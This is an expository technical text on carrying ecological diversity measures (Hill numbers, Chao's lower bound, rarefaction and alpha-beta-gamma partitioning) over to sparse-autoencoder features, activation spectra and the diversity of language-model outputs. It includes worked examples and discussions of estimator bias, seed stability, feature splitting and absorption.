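*A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) adds an order below 1, comparing small networks before and after training at orders ½, 1, 2 and infinity. It computes shares from determinants of blocks of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Training made these shares more concentrated at every order and in every network. The variance Kapil and Upla measured became less concentrated during training, but the two results do not conflict, because the spread of a layer's activations is a different quantity from its response to small input changes.

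## Rare features that the sample misses

Every feature count for a trained network comes from a finite sample of inputs. A latent that fires once in a million tokens probably won't fire in a sample of a hundred thousand, and its share in that sample is then zero. The diversity order determines how much these missing features distort the count.

### What a sample does to each order

Suppose 100 equally common latents in a layer account for 99 per cent of the firings, and 100,000 equally rare ones account for the other 1 per cent. We record 10,000 firings and treat each as an independent draw. About 100 of them come from rare latents, nearly all from different ones.

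| Order | True count | Typical count in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,100 | 200 |
| 1 | 113 | 105 |
| 2 | 102 | 101 |

The order-0 count keeps growing as we read more text. Even after 10 million firings, more than a third of the rare latents would still be missing. The order-1 count is 7 per cent too low, and the order-2 count is 1 per cent too low. If the layer had 10 million rare latents with the same total share, the sample would look the same, but the true order-1 count would rise to 119.

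For firing counts, the small error at order 2 has an almost complete remedy. Let xᵢ be the number of times latent i fired and n the total number of firings. Then

Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

is an unbiased estimator of Σ pᵢ², meaning that its average over all possible samples is exactly right. It is the fraction of pairs of different firings that come from the same latent, and any such pair matches with probability Σ pᵢ². The usual sum, Σ (xᵢ/n)², also pairs each firing with itself. Those pairs always match, so the sum is too large and the count too low. The reciprocal of the unbiased sum still has a slight upward bias, and it is infinite if no latent fires twice.

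The correction can be large. With 1,000 equally common latents and 1,000 firings, the uncorrected counts are about 632 at order 0, 564 at order 1 and 500 at order 2. Order 2 is the least accurate here because there are no rare latents for the lower orders to miss. The correction brings the order-2 count close to 1,000.

Orders 0 and 1 have no unbiased estimator, because the average value of anything we compute from n draws is a polynomial in the shares, and neither the number of types (order 0) nor the entropy (order 1) is a polynomial. The sum of squares behind order 2 is a polynomial, as are the sums behind orders 3, 4 and so on.

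### A lower bound on the unseen

The latents that fired only once or twice give some information about those that did not fire. Let f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of latents that fired exactly once and exactly twice. If we take one firing out of the sample at random, the chance that its latent appears nowhere else in the sample is f₁/n. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the total share of unseen latents. The same reasoning gives the latents that fired once a total share of 2f₂/n, or 2f₂/(n f₁) each on average. If unseen latents are no more common than that, there must be at least

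(f₁/n) ÷ (2f₂/(n f₁)) = f₁²/(2f₂)

of them. Adding the number observed, S_obs, gives the lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

S_obs + f₁²/(2f₂)

Two invented layers show how it can change a ranking:

| Layer | Latents observed | f₁ | f₂ | Unseen, at least | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 800 | 400 | 800 | 5,800 |
| B | 5,300 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 5,350 |

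B has more observed latents, but A has the higher estimate because so many of its latents fired only once. This does not prove that A has more latents, because both estimates are lower bounds and B could have a thousand more latents that are too rare to be counted in f₁ or f₂.

False singletons also inflate the estimate. In microbiology they come from sequencing errors, a problem that *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* addresses. In an autoencoder, they could come from tiny positive activations that ReLU leaves in place. If 200 latents in B each fired once this way, B would have 5,500 observed latents and an f₁ of 300, and its estimate would be 5,950, above A's.

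### Equal samples or equal coverage

Ecologists often avoid extrapolation by shrinking the larger sample, a method called rarefaction. They calculate how many types a random subset of a given size would contain on average, so that they can compare two samples at the same size.

Comparing samples of equal size can hide real differences in richness. Suppose one layer has 100 equally common latents and another has 200. After 100 firings in each layer, we expect to have seen 63 latents in the first and 79 in the second, a ratio of only 1.24. The ratio is too low because the samples differ in coverage, the share of all a layer's firings that come from latents seen in the sample. Coverage is 63 per cent for the first layer and 39 per cent for the second. At equal coverage, the ratio is 2, which is the true ratio. A simple estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of latents seen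 exactly once and n is the number of firings in the sample. *On species richness and rarefaction* argues that comparisons at equal size and at equal coverage measure different aspects of a change in richness.

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, applied both methods to beetles from two sites at Osa in Costa Rica:

| Comparison | Second-growth site | Old-growth site |
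|---|---|---|
| All beetles (976 and 237) | 140 species | 112 species |
| 237 beetles from each | 70 | 112 |
| 65 per cent coverage at each | 31 | 112 |
| Chao's lower bound | 284 | 465 |

The second-growth site has more species in the raw data only because its sample is four times as large. Which site comes out ahead also depends on the sample size we use to compare them. With 5 beetles from each site, the second-growth site is slightly ahead (4.68 species against 4.65). With 10 they are level, and with 25 the old-growth site leads by 19.2 to 18.1.

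Choosing a sample size resembles choosing a diversity order. The expected number of species in a sample of two individuals is 2 − Σ pᵢ², which gives communities the same ranking as diversity of order 2. As the sample grows, the ranking approaches that of order 0.

Chao and Jost also list how many species occurred at each frequency, which is enough to compute the counts for the other orders. The corrected order-1 counts below depend on the same assumption about unseen species as Chao's formula.

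| Order | Second growth, raw | Old growth, raw | Second growth, corrected | Old growth, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 112 | 284 | 465 |
| 1 | 51 | 58 | 59 | 123 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 22.5 | 29.7 | 24.8 |

The raw counts give the same ranking at orders 0 and 2 but the reverse ranking at order 1. After correction, orders 0 and 1 agree, and order 2 gives the reverse ranking. The reversal at order 2 is uncertain, because the gap of 4.9 is smaller than its standard error of roughly 5.6.

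### Whether richness can be estimated at all

Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013) argue in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* that samples alone cannot reveal the number of species in a microbial community, or even which of two communities has more. One of their examples is a soil sample from Brazil with 26,079 individuals and 2,880 species. They constructed three communities that could have produced it, with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species. In each, the very rare species make up 0.5 per cent of the total, and the three rarefaction curves coincide up to the size of the sample.

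They then simulated three communities whose shares follow power laws and sampled 20,000 individuals from each:

| Community | True species | True order 1 | True order 2 | Species observed | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50,000 | 640 | 35 | 4,800 | 15,000 |
| C2 | 200,000 | 100 | 11 | 2,400 | 8,300 |
| C3 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 4.5 | 690 | 1,800 |

Chao's estimates are all valid lower bounds, but they reverse the true order-0 ranking of the communities. They match the ranking at orders 1 and 2 instead, because the sample contains almost none of the rare types. So even when the number of observed types and the order-1 count rank communities the same way, that is poor evidence that the true order-0 count does too.

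Chao and Jost argue that rarefaction to equal coverage finds the correct richness ranking more efficiently than rarefaction to equal size. That may be true in general, but it would not correct the ranking in this example. At 20,000 individuals, C1 has lower coverage than C3, so equalizing coverage means shrinking C3's sample, which pushes C3's count even further below C1's.

The two sides are closer on what to compute. In *Estimating diversity and entropy profiles via discovery rates of new species*, Chao and Jost (2015) also reject relying on a single number and estimate the whole profile. Their estimate treats unseen species much as Haegeman and colleagues' lower estimate does, and at order 0 both reduce to Chao's bound. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to report such an estimate without an upper estimate beside it.

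Haegeman and colleagues get their upper estimate by assuming that each unseen species has only one individual in the entire community. The lower and upper estimates are identical at order 2. Below order 1 they are far apart, in simulations with up to a million sampled individuals and in nine microbial datasets from soil and seawater. Haegeman and colleagues therefore recommend orders 1 and 2.

Order 1 is less reliable than this recommendation suggests. In the Brazilian soil sample, the unseen species make up an estimated 4.5 per cent of the community. If the community has 10¹⁵ individuals, the figure Haegeman and colleagues use for illustration, the upper estimate at order 1 is nearly three times the lower one. Any smaller difference between two such communities could be due to the unseen species.

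Another approach is to assume a family of distributions for the shares and fit it to the sample. McGregor, Parsons and colleagues (2026) use a Bayesian model of this type in *Microbial Diversity Estimation and Hill Number Calculation Using the Hierarchical Pitman‐Yor Process*. Haegeman and colleagues object to fitted distributions because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed tail, and one cannot tell from the sample whether that tail is right.

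### Carrying the estimators over to latents

Unlike the number of species in soil, the size of an autoencoder's dictionary is known. In Pythia's MLP 1, about 21,000 of 32,768 latents fired, so a larger sample could raise the order-0 count by at most about 56 per cent. This limit applies only to the autoencoder's latents, and the network may represent features that are not in the dictionary.

Tokens in the same text are not independent. A latent for chess notation may fire fifty times in one article and nowhere else in the sample. If we count tokens, it looks common and does not contribute to f₁, so Chao's formula underestimates how many similar latents are missing. Species also occur in clumps, and *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison* (Colwell, Chao and colleagues, 2012) reports that models based on whole sampling units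 generally give lower rarefied richness than models that draw individuals one at a time.

Treating each text as one sampling unit solves this problem, provided the texts are independent. Then f₁ is the number of latents that fire in exactly one text, and f₂ is the number that fire in exactly two. With many texts, Chao's bound still holds even if latents tend to fire together, because the bound depends only on averages for each latent.

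The other difference is that activations are magnitudes. The estimator with xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) fails for summed activation because subtracting 1 makes sense only when xᵢ is a count of firings. If we measured all activations in units ten times smaller, the estimate would change even though each feature's share of the total stayed the same.

The idea behind the estimator still works if we pair texts instead of firings. Let zᵢₛ be the summed activation of latent i in text s, and let Tₛ be the total for all latents in that text. Then the order-2 count is approximately

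((Σₛ Tₛ)² − Σₛ Tₛ²) / Σᵢ ((Σₛ zᵢₛ)² − Σₛ zᵢₛ²)

Subtracting the squares removes the product of each text with itself. The numerator and denominator are then unbiased up to a common factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. Only a small bias from the division remains. A researcher needs only two running sums for each latent and two for the totals.

| Quantity | With firings, by text | With summed activation, by text |
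|---|---|---|
| Chao's bound (order 0) | works | works, because it only requires knowing whether a latent fired |
| Share of unseen latents | firings of latents found in one text ÷ all firings | activation of latents found in one text ÷ all activation |
| Order 1 | no unbiased estimator | no unbiased estimator |
| Sum of squares (order 2) | pairs of texts | pairs of texts |

For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that F levelled off after 20,000 samples. Because F is an order-1 count, this does not show that the sample contains nearly all the latents that can fire. If the 11,768 silent latents in MLP 1 all fired on a larger sample and took 0.1 per cent of the activation in equal parts, F would rise from 5,600 to about 5,650 by Leinster's chain rule. That rise would be hard to see on a graph, but the order-0 count would rise from 21,000 to 32,768.

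### Too few inputs for a covariance spectrum

The participation ratio, the order-2 count of a covariance spectrum, has the same kind of bias as the uncorrected order-2 count of firings. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives an approximate rule for it. With P inputs and Q recorded neurons from a much larger population,

1/raw ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

The rule assumes that the true value, the number of inputs and the number of neurons are all large, and that overall activation strength is about the same across inputs and across neurons. For a true value of 50, with 200 inputs and 100 neurons, it predicts a raw participation ratio of about 29.

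Neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region, but in a language model we can record a whole layer, so the 1/Q term drops out. The rule then gives:

| Inputs | Raw value if the true value is 100 | Raw value if the true value is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 32 | 39 |
| 483 | 83 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 196 |

With 48 inputs, a twofold difference between two layers shrinks to about 20 per cent. If the layers have different numbers of inputs, their ranking can reverse. For example, a layer with a true value of 200 measured on 48 inputs looks smaller than a layer with a true value of 100 measured on 483 inputs.

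Using the same number of inputs for both layers does not always prevent this. When some inputs produce much stronger activations than others, the effective number of inputs falls. Suppose two layers have true values of 100 and 110, and we measure both on 500 inputs. If the second layer's activations are so uneven that its effective number of inputs is only 100, the raw values are 83 and 52.

The correction again leaves out products of an observation with itself. Let xᵢₐ be the activation of neuron a on input i. Ignoring the subtraction of each neuron's mean, the participation ratio is the average of xᵢₐ²xⱼᵦ² divided by the average of xᵢₐxⱼₐxᵢᵦxⱼᵦ, over all inputs i and j and all neurons a and β. When i and j are the same input, the product in the denominator is a square and cannot be negative, so these terms inflate the denominator and lower the ratio. The corrected version averages only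 over terms where i differs from j and a differs from β. Also subtracting the means requires products of up to four different inputs.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* tests the correction on noisy simulated data with a true dimensionality of 50. The corrected estimate stays close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a very small bias when there are few inputs or neurons. On four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, it also changed less than the other estimates when the researchers used only part of the data.

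They then used a Llama 3 model with 4,096 neurons per layer and 483 sentences in each of nine languages, taking the activations at each sentence's last token. As expected, correcting for the limited number of inputs produced nearly all of the improvement, while correcting only for the limited number of neurons was no better than the raw estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, the raw participation ratio was much too low in every layer, but its pattern across layers was still roughly right, rising towards the middle and then falling. The corrected values showed finer differences between layers. The raw ratio may therefore be adequate for broad trends measured on equal samples, but it is a weak basis for ranking layers with similar values.

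Using one token per sentence also avoids dependence between tokens. If a researcher uses every token, the average should exclude all pairs from the same text, not just pairs of identical tokens, because different tokens from the same text are correlated.

The method also works for orders 3, 4 and higher whole numbers, which likewise depend on sums of powers of the eigenvalues, but it does not work for order 1. A study that reports both the effective rank (order 1) and the participation ratio (order 2) can therefore use it to correct only the participation ratio. The true order-2 count of a spectrum never exceeds its order-1 count, so if the corrected participation ratio is clearly above the raw effective rank, the sample is too small to trust the effective rank.

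## Splitting diversity within and between layers, seeds or models

Two layers with 100 equally common features each may have between 100 and 200 distinct features in total, depending on how many they share. Counting each layer separately does not show how many they share. In ecology, gamma diversity is the count for all the communities pooled, alpha diversity is an average of the counts within communities, and beta diversity measures how much the communities differ. In a neural network, a community could be a layer, an autoencoder trained from one random seed, or a whole model.

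### Adding and multiplying

Robert Whittaker, who introduced the three terms in 1960, defined beta as gamma divided by alpha. If two communities each have 100 equally common species and share none, alpha is 100, gamma is 200 and beta is 2, meaning there are effectively two distinct communities. Russell Lande (1996), in *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities*, instead defined beta as gamma minus alpha. With either definition, researchers usually measure alpha and gamma and calculate beta from them, according to a page from Texas State University.

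Lande subtracted raw indices, including the Gini–Simpson index (1 minus the sum of squared shares). Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, objected that this can hide a complete difference between communities. The first row of the table is his example:

| Two communities | Gini–Simpson alpha | Gini–Simpson gamma | Beta by subtraction | Beta from order-2 counts |
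|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal species each, none shared | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 2 equal species each, none shared | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2 |
| 2 equal species each, one shared | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.33 |

By subtraction, the communities that share half their species appear 25 times as different as the 100-species communities that share none. The index cannot exceed 1, so when alpha is 0.99, at most 0.01 is left for beta. Dividing the raw indices doesn't help either, since the ratio for the communities that share no species is only 0.995/0.990, or 1.005. The indices have to be converted to effective numbers before they are divided.

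Subtraction works for Shannon entropy because, at order 1, adding entropies is equivalent to multiplying counts. For the 100-species communities, the entropy is ln 100 within communities and ln 200 when pooled. The difference is ln 2, which corresponds to a count of 2.

At order 0, subtraction gives the number of species missing from an average community. This is 100 for the 100-species communities and 2 for the two-species communities with none in common. A conservationist may well want that number, but it does not measure how different the communities are.

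### Which average to use for alpha

Jost derives the formula for alpha from the requirement that beta should not depend on it. Let community j have weight wⱼ and let Sⱼ be its sum of shares raised to the power q. If the communities share no species, a species with share p in community j has share wⱼp in the pool, so the pooled sum is Σ wⱼ^q Sⱼ. For gamma to equal alpha times beta, this must equal alpha's sum multiplied by beta's sum. If every community has the same S, alpha's sum must also be S, which makes beta's sum Σ wⱼ^q. Dividing gives

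alpha = (Σ wⱼ^q Sⱼ / Σ wⱼ^q)^(1/(1−q))

With equal weights, alpha is the ordinary mean of the counts at order 0, their geometric mean at order 1 and their harmonic mean at order 2. Beta then ranges from 1, when the communities are identical, to the number of communities, when they have nothing in common.

Using the ordinary mean at order 2 can give a meaningless beta. Suppose one layer has 100 equally common features and another has a single feature of its own. Their order-2 counts are 100 and 1, with a mean of 50.5, but the pooled count is only 3.96. Dividing the pooled count by this mean gives a beta of 0.08, less than a tenth of a layer. The harmonic mean is 1.98, which gives the correct beta of 2.

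### The replies and a partial settlement

In a 2010 forum on the dispute in the journal *Ecology*, Joseph Veech and Thomas Crist argued in *Diversity partitioning without statistical independence of alpha and beta* that a partition can be useful even if alpha and beta are correlated. Defining beta by division does not prevent such correlations. If gamma varies across regions independently of alpha, regions with a high alpha will tend to have a low beta, because beta is gamma divided by alpha. Statistical independence differs from Jost's independence, which means that the value of alpha places no limit on beta.

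In *Multiplicative partition of true diversity yields independent alpha and beta components*, Baselga (2010) sided with Jost because beta can be compared between systems with different mean alphas only if it is independent of mean alpha. Baselga treats independence of differences in alpha between sites as a separate property. Measures that depend on those differences do not distinguish turnover, where sites replace one another's species, from nestedness, where a poorer site has a subset of a richer site's species.

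Order-0 beta has this limitation for layers too. If one layer has 100 features and another has only 50 of those, alpha is 75, gamma is 100 and beta is 1.33. Two layers with 75 features each, 50 of them shared, also have a beta of 1.33. Beta therefore can't distinguish a pair in which one layer's features all appear in the other from a pair in which each layer has some features of its own.

The participants largely agreed on converting indices to effective numbers before partitioning them. Tuomisto (2017) likewise reserves the word "diversity" for effective numbers and partitions gamma by multiplication. Anne Chao, Chun-Huo Chiu and T. C. Hsieh (2012), in *Proposing a resolution to debates on diversity partitioning*, then showed that the choice between adding and multiplying matters less than it seems. For N equally weighted communities, subtracting effective numbers gives gamma − alpha, which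 is at most (N − 1) × alpha. Dividing by that maximum gives

(gamma − alpha) / ((N − 1) × alpha) = (beta − 1)/(N − 1)

where beta on the right is Whittaker's ratio. Both methods therefore lead to the same measure of difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The settlement leaves the order open.

### Unequal weights

Jost also found that order 1 is special when communities have unequal weights. Suppose layer A has a weight of 0.9 and two features with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, while layer B has a weight of 0.1 and only the first feature. The pooled shares are 0.64 and 0.36.

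| Order | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.92 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.98 |

At order 2, the average diversity within the two layers is greater than their pooled diversity, so the effective number of distinct layers is less than one. Order 0 avoids this only because the weights given to the layers drop out of the formula.

At order 1, beta is the exponential of the mutual information between features and layers. Mutual information measures how much knowing the layer reduces uncertainty about the feature. It is never negative, so beta is never below 1. Leinster uses mutual information and related quantities to describe how communities make up a larger whole.

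In 2014, Chiu, Jost and Chao proposed a different alpha, which treats each combination of a species and a community as a separate type, counts those types, and divides by the number of communities. Beta then stays between 1 and N at every order. But this beta compares absolute amounts, so two layers with identical shares and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an order-2 beta of 1.64 rather than 1. A researcher who only wants to compare shares can avoid this by weighting every layer equally, even if some have much more activation than others.

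### Two invented pairs of layers

The order can greatly change how different two layers appear. In the table, each layer of the "rare private" pair has 10 shared features with a share of 0.09 each and 100 private features with a share of 0.001 each. Each layer of the "common private" pair has 100 shared features with a share of 0.007 each and one private feature with a share of 0.3. All layers have equal weight.

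| Pair | Order | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare private | 0 | 110 | 210 | 1.91 |
| Rare private | 1 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 1.07 |
| Rare private | 2 | 12.33 | 12.34 | 1.0006 |
| Common private | 0 | 101 | 102 | 1.01 |
| Common private | 1 | 46.3 | 57.0 | 1.23 |
| Common private | 2 | 10.5 | 20.0 | 1.90 |

The two "rare private" layers look almost wholly different at order 0 and almost identical at order 2. The two "common private" layers show the opposite pattern, so the pair that looks more different at order 0 looks less different at order 2. Unlike an effective number, beta can rise with the order, because it is a ratio of two effective numbers.

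At order 1, beta is 2^u if the shared features have the same shares in both layers and a fraction u of each layer's total belongs to private features. This explains the values for the two pairs, 2^0.1 = 1.07 and 2^0.3 = 1.23. Beta is the same whether the private total belongs to one feature or a hundred.

Field data also show a contrast between orders. Wagner, Wildi and Ewald (2000), in *Additive partitioning of plant species diversity in an agricultural mosaic landscape*, recorded plants in 1,280 one-square-metre plots in central Switzerland. They partitioned richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson diversity across four levels (plot, patch, habitat type and landscape). The mix of habitats had a large effect on richness but little effect on evenness, as one would expect if habitats differed mainly in their rare species. But the partition was additive, so the Simpson index's upper limit of 1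 may account for some of the contrast. If the index were already 0.9 within plots, the three higher levels together could add at most 0.1.

### A common list of features

To compute gamma, researchers first need to decide which latents in different autoencoders count as the same feature. Ecologists can recognise an oak in two different forests, but sharing the index 512 doesn't mean that two autoencoders' latents represent the same feature.

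One method is to match latents after training. If both autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same network, researchers can compare the latents' dictionary directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and researchers accept the pairs whose similarity is above some threshold. A higher threshold leaves more latents unmatched, which raises beta. Autoencoders trained on different networks have directions in different spaces, so researchers can instead compare when their latents fire on the same text.

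The other method is to train a single dictionary on several layers or models. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, has one set of latents but a separate set of directions for each layer or model it reconstructs. If a latent's direction is near zero in length in one model, the latent belongs only to the others. SharedSAE's dictionary for four language models also gives them a common list of latents.

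Joint training can create false differences between models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after chat fine-tuning and found that the usual sparsity penalty made some shared latents appear to belong only to the fine-tuned model. These latents falsely raise beta diversity, mainly at order 0 unless their shares are large.

### How many latents recur across seeds

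In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, autoencoders with different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Seeds also produced different latents in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active were less stable across seeds than ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

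This percentage is an order-0 measure because every latent counts once, however rarely it fires. If two dictionaries of equal size share a fraction s of their latents, the order-0 beta is 2 − s, or 1.7 here. Dead latents complicate this conversion because they do not belong in the order-0 count, but they probably rarely match a latent in the other dictionary and so lower the percentage.

The overlap at order 1 depends on how much activation the unmatched 70 per cent of latents carry. If the matched latents have the same shares in both autoencoders, the formula 2^u gives:

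| Unmatched latents' share of activation | Order-1 beta |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.62 |
| 20% | 1.15 |
| 5% | 1.04 |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction, which suggests that the true figure is closer to the bottom of the table. But the information a latent carries is not the same as its share of activation, and beta at order 1 or 2 can't be computed from the overlap percentage without those shares. Order-2 beta could still be high if a few very active latents fail to match.

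Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging number in a position paper arguing that researchers should prioritize consistency between seeds. They pair the latents of two dictionaries and average the similarity of the pairs. With suitable settings, this average reached 0.80 on language-model activations. Every pair again has equal weight, but the average does not convert to a beta, because it could be 0.80 if every pair is fairly similar or if four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated. The measurement also differs from Paulo and Belrose's, so the two results need not conflict.

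Good scores on other tests do not show that latents recur. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained the directions of some autoencoders to stay close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Two autoencoders with different random starts could therefore both score well while having almost no directions in common.

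Training more than two seeds would help to show whether the unmatched latents are unique to each run or come from a shared pool, which two seeds cannot determine. If every run finds the same 30 per cent of latents and the rest are unique to each run, the order-0 beta for ten runs will be 0.3 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.3. If each run instead draws its unstable latents from a large but limited pool, later runs will increasingly find latents that earlier runs have already found, and beta will level off.

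### Differences between the outputs of language models

Researchers have also used alpha, beta and gamma to compare what language models write. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that models repeat themselves and each other so much that they form an "Artificial Hivemind". In September 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* re-examined their evidence. The researchers asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, with 50 responses per model and topic. They used a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, so the spectra describe the texts, not the internal features of the 15 models.

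The researchers computed the effective rank (order 1) and participation ratio (order 2) at three scales. Alpha is the average over the 15 models, and gamma is the count for all 750 responses on a topic. For beta, they took each model's average embedding, or centroid, and computed the counts for the spectrum of the 15 centroids. They also tried five rewordings of the prompt, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The first three rows give averages over the topics:

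| Scale | Order 1, plain prompt | Order 1, poet prompt | Order 2, plain prompt | Order 2, poet prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 17.4 | 28.9 | 9.3 | 19.2 |
| Beta (centroids) | 6.47 | 8.14 | 4.59 | 5.80 |
| Gamma | 43.7 | 120.2 | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Gamma ÷ alpha | 2.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The poet prompt raised every count at both orders. The two orders also ranked the six prompts almost identically for alpha and gamma. For beta, the top two prompts swapped places, but the gaps between them are much too small to be evidence of a reversal. The poet prompt had 25.9 per cent and the plain prompt 25.7 per cent at order 1, compared with 26.4 and 27.5 per cent at order 2.

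The centroid beta is the number of directions in which the models' averages differ, not Whittaker's ratio. It is at most 14 for 15 models, and doubling every distance between the centroids would leave it unchanged. The researchers also measured how tightly the centroids' directions cluster. Compared with the plain prompt, four of the five rewordings made them cluster slightly more tightly, and the fifth made them spread out by 4 per cent. So the rewordings made the models differ in more directions without moving them much further apart.

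Dividing gamma by alpha, as in the last row of the table, does not give a proper beta either. Different models have different eigenvectors, so their spectra have no common list of types. Suppose two models both have a variance of 1 in each of the same ten directions, and their centroids are 20 units apart in an eleventh. Each model has a participation ratio of 10. The pooled spectrum has an additional eigenvalue of 100, which lowers its participation ratio, gamma, to 1.2. Moving the models further apart would lower gamma even more, but the centroid beta would be exactly 1 at any distance.

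Sample size also inflates the ratios in the table. Alpha comes from 50 responses per model and gamma from 750, so alpha is underestimated more. After the approximate correction for the number of inputs, the order-2 ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.2 for the plain prompt and from 2.3 to about 1.5 for the poet prompt, which leaves a smaller increase between the two prompts.

In the study, measures of spread and counts of directions gave nearly opposite results for responses about time. Within models, these responses had the lowest total variance of the 12 topics, but they were the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. The responses stayed close together, but their variation was spread over many directions. Both counts use each direction's share of the total variance, so they don't reflect how small that total is.

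Responses can vary in more directions without containing more ideas. When a language model sorted 100 responses per topic and prompt into ideas, the order-1 count rose from 3.34 with the plain prompt to 3.99 with the poet prompt, but the increase was not statistically significant. However, the researchers discarded ideas with fewer than ten responses, and the fraction of responses they couldn't classify rose from 20 to about 40 per cent. If some of those responses contain rare new ideas, the order-0 count could have risen much more.

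A separate set of labels for the time metaphors allows a proper partition. The labels record what each response compares time to, such as a river or a thief. Of the 750 responses, 617 gave a single metaphor and 132 offered a menu of several. The two groups contain almost the same number of comparisons, 617 and 612. The published frequencies give the following counts with equal weights, treating the 23 rarest comparisons as a single type at orders 1 and 2:

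| Order | Single metaphors | Menus | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 36 or 37 | about 24 | 37 | about 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.53 |

Beta falls from order 0 to order 1 and then rises. At order 0, the groups differ because 26 of the comparisons appear only in menus. At order 2, they differ because the river makes up 85 per cent of the single metaphors but 13 per cent of the comparisons in menus.

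The researchers applied the same labelling to 2,150 responses from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. The order-2 counts below come from the published frequencies, again with the rarest comparisons as one type:

| Responses | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models | 37 | 6.23 | 3.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues' 43 models | 144 | 7.11 | 3.1 |

The 43-model set has the more diverse metaphors at orders 0 and 1 but the less diverse at order 2. The reversal between orders 1 and 2 depends on a single model, whose long brainstorming lists supplied 37 per cent of the comparisons in that set. Without that model, the set has 78 comparisons at order 0 and an order-1 count of 2.05, so the ranking reverses between orders 0 and 1 instead. The set's lead at order 0 may partly reflect its larger sample.

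## Features that overlap or split

Every count so far treats two latents in a dictionary as completely different types, even if their directions are nearly parallel or they respond to the same property in different texts. If an autoencoder splits one feature among several latents, the count changes even though the network is the same.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE uses several latents for what could be a single feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general.

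The finer latents may reflect real distinctions in the network, but training can favour splitting even when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data whose two features formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. In the language model GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found at least ten latents for a single two-valued attribute. Most of these latents fired on separate, small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

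It is unclear whether splitting ever stops. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a first one. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the directions' variance with about four latents per direction, which suggests that many of the original latents were combinations. By contrast, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a sufficiently sparse dictionary is unique under certain conditions, and that the features of small SAEs persist in larger ones.

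In absorption, a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent takes over. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. Removing the "short" latent cut the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary width and sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds, and all the tests on trained models used first letters.

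Absorption happens because of the sparsity penalty. Since "short" always begins with S, separate latents for the word and the letter would both have to fire whenever the word appears. A single latent whose direction is the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty.

Absorption changes each feature's share of summed activation. Suppose a general feature is present alone on 30 per cent of tokens and together with a specific feature on another 10 per cent. Both features have strength 1 whenever they are present, and their directions are perpendicular. Without absorption, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the order-2 count is 1.47. With full absorption and dictionary directions of length 1, the shares are 0.68 and 0.32, and the order-2 count rises to 1.77. The order-0 count is 2 in both cases.

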